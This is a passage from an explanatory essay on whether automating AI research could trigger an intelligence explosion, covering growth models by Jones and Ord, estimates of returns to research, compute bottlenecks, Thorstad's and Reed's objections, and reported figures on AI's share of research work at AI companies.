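δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The parameter β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can sustain falls to 81 percent of its previous level if β is 0.3, or to 62 percent if β is 0.7.

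With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows down. The result can change if AI does the research. Let A now measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, and let C be the computing power available. A system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so the number of AI researchers is L = C × A. Jones's formula then becomes

δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

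If computing power stays fixed, this is the first model again, with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises its output by 41 percent. Ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies growth by 0.81, so growth speeds up by about 15 percent (1.41 × 0.81 ≈ 1.15). If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and growth slows by 13 percent with each doubling.

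### What the model leaves out

Ord points out that AI in this model becomes cheaper to run but not more intelligent. He calls the result a "labour explosion". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that such a model implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

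Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching an asymptote. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. Capability becomes enormous but is still finite at every date. The standard model can't produce this pattern, because in that model any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote.

Ord's most important correction concerns the time each cycle of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. If each cycle took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, and even a fixed gain per cycle would add up to infinity. If the cycles instead take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, and so on (12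 divided by the number of the cycle), only a limited number fit into any finite period, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain per cycle.

The same is true if cycles can't get shorter than some minimum, and Ord thinks they probably can't. A training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026), and Ord expects a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology to take decades. Cycles in which an AI rewrites the software around itself can take only seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

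A minimum cycle length still allows very fast growth. If each cycle takes three months and doubles capability, capability grows 16-fold in a year and about a millionfold in five years. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while the cycles got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a program's error rate falls from one in 100 tasks to one in 1,000 and eventually to zero, its time between failures becomes infinite, but it has only become reliable at those tasks. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would not show that a system matched human intelligence at anything METR doesn't test.

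### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research productivity had fallen in many fields, including agriculture and medicine. The semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the historical rate.

These figures also support the case for accelerating progress, though they look like strong evidence against it. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count. If better chips had supplied new researchers in proportion, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. But chips can't do research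 by themselves, so the industry had to hire people.

Economists define the return to research as the number of times the result doubles for each doubling of effort. In Jones's model it equals λ/β when growth is steady, so it is above 1 exactly when Ord's r is above 1, though the two numbers differ. Tadepalli compares his estimate for AI with earlier estimates for software by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

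| Field | Estimated by | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and 21 co-authors, a group that includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply once AI did all the research. If the return stayed at those levels and nothing else held progress back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. What now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

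The ranges are wide because nobody knows how fast AI algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for every part of the process combined. If research effort triples each year, the first figure gives a return of about 0.4, which means progress would slow down, and the second gives 2.1, which means it would accelerate.

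Tadepalli's own model requires AI both to get more research done with the same computing power and to become able to do more of the tasks involved. If AI only becomes more efficient at its present tasks, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Each kind of improvement needs a return above 1, and he estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks.

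When he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. The published data therefore barely favour either answer, and he stresses that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The estimate for the range of tasks may be too high. Tadepalli infers it from the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 test tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. This assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. But choosing which problem to work on may take a good researcher only an afternoon and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

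### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Tadepalli's calculation covers the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power needed for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether extra thinking can replace extra computing power in AI research. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other, so research could speed up without more chips. In a second model, which allows for experiments that grow along with the largest AI systems, they are almost perfect complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.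 A million extra AI researchers would then achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, particularly on wages and computing power for research.

The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments can show researchers what will work in large systems. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer gives a reason for doubt. If the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with computing power, a small test would have missed most of it.

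Even perfect knowledge of what works might not be enough if better algorithms need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals

(the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until T rises too.

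Progress may also stall if AI improves only some steps of the training process, just as time spent waiting limits how much a project gains from faster thinking. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the other steps.

Companies can loosen these limits by using the income from better AI to buy more chips. This feedback loop is slower, because factories and data centres take years to build, but it doesn't depend on better software alone.

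### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. He adds that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and that physical limits and available resources constrain growth. He also cites the finding that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. Progress could continue even if he is right, because his argument requires only that acceleration is unlikely to last.

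Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion. He needs β to be larger than λ, and Bloom's evidence shows only that β is above zero. For chips, research productivity fell for decades, yet the return to research was still about five.

The evidence about linear gains depends on the scale, as the example of chess ratings showed. Ord adds that a change of scale can't settle whether growth leads to an asymptote. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Neither defenders nor sceptics of an intelligence explosion can therefore create or remove an asymptote by switching between the two.

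Ord's other reply is that acceleration can be brief and still cover an enormous range of ability. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, capability rises a thousandfold in under six years and is then growing only four times as fast as at the start. Growth could end there, well short of any asymptote, and still leave people far behind. Genewein and colleagues take a similar position, citing Thorstad and calling sustained growth towards an asymptote a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to slow growth well before that point, but say nobody knows where this would be.

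Thorstad is persuasive against unlimited runaway growth, but less persuasive against a burst of a few years. His argument about bottlenecks does apply to a burst, though, and the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two models shows that nobody has answered it. All the estimates of the return to research come from a period when companies were adding both people and chips, so nobody has yet observed how quickly AI software improves when only software is improving.

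### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, rises by about 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, that gain would have to multiply research effort by 2.7 to produce another gain of the same size, which is about 15 percent more effort for each point.

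The actual figure has been closer to 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their productivity gain.

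Modest changes in these inputs would change the conclusion. If the return to research is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, AI needs to add only about 8 percent to productivity per point, and the feedback would already be strong enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is too small with either estimate of the return. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, AI was adding 19 percent per point by the end. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is growing.

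The companies' own measures of how much they use AI have risen very quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to its internal use of AI for coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

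AI also seems to be getting better at choosing the next step in research. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

These figures mostly measure how much work AI does, and are weak evidence of how much faster the research advances. If AI writes 80 percent of the code but programmers previously spent only a quarter of their time writing it, the direct saving is at most a fifth of their time. The companies also produce the figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was leading.

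So far, the pace of improvement in AI's measured abilities has not doubled for any sustained period. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the Epoch index was still close to the trend it had followed since 2024. Each year, the leading companies' staff had been growing two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. AI's help may have kept progress steady while ideas got harder to find, in which case it would be important but hard to see in the results.

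### Whether better AI research helps in other fields

AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep improving AI. A company might therefore see its training costs fall and its test scores rise ever faster, while its models remain mediocre at most jobs.

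Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), an essay he admits contains "bombastic claims", that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise on. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their work, but for most jobs there is only writing about the work. Reed compares this to teaching a machine chess from commentary instead of games. Even a system that learned far more from each example would not improve at a job for which it had no examples.

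Reed doubts that simulations could supply the missing information, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. Some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, an AI can't work out by thought alone exactly what customers would pay for a product they have never seen. He concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only after companies have put it to work there.

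Current results are consistent with his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But firms adopt new technology slowly, so the survey can't show what the best systems could do in those firms.

Reed probably underestimates how much can carry over from one task to another. People starting a new job have no data from it either, but their general skills help them learn it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow research might discover a way for AI to learn like this, on the job and from very few examples. Reed replies that researchers couldn't recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The rapid rise in scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this, although games give clear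 and immediate feedback that is often missing in a hospital or a negotiation.

Even with such a method, AI would need time to learn each job. A trainee surgeon needs years of operations, and a better algorithm doesn't make patients recover faster. But a thousand copies that shared what they learned could collect a thousand trainees' worth of experience in one year, if enough hospitals let them practise.
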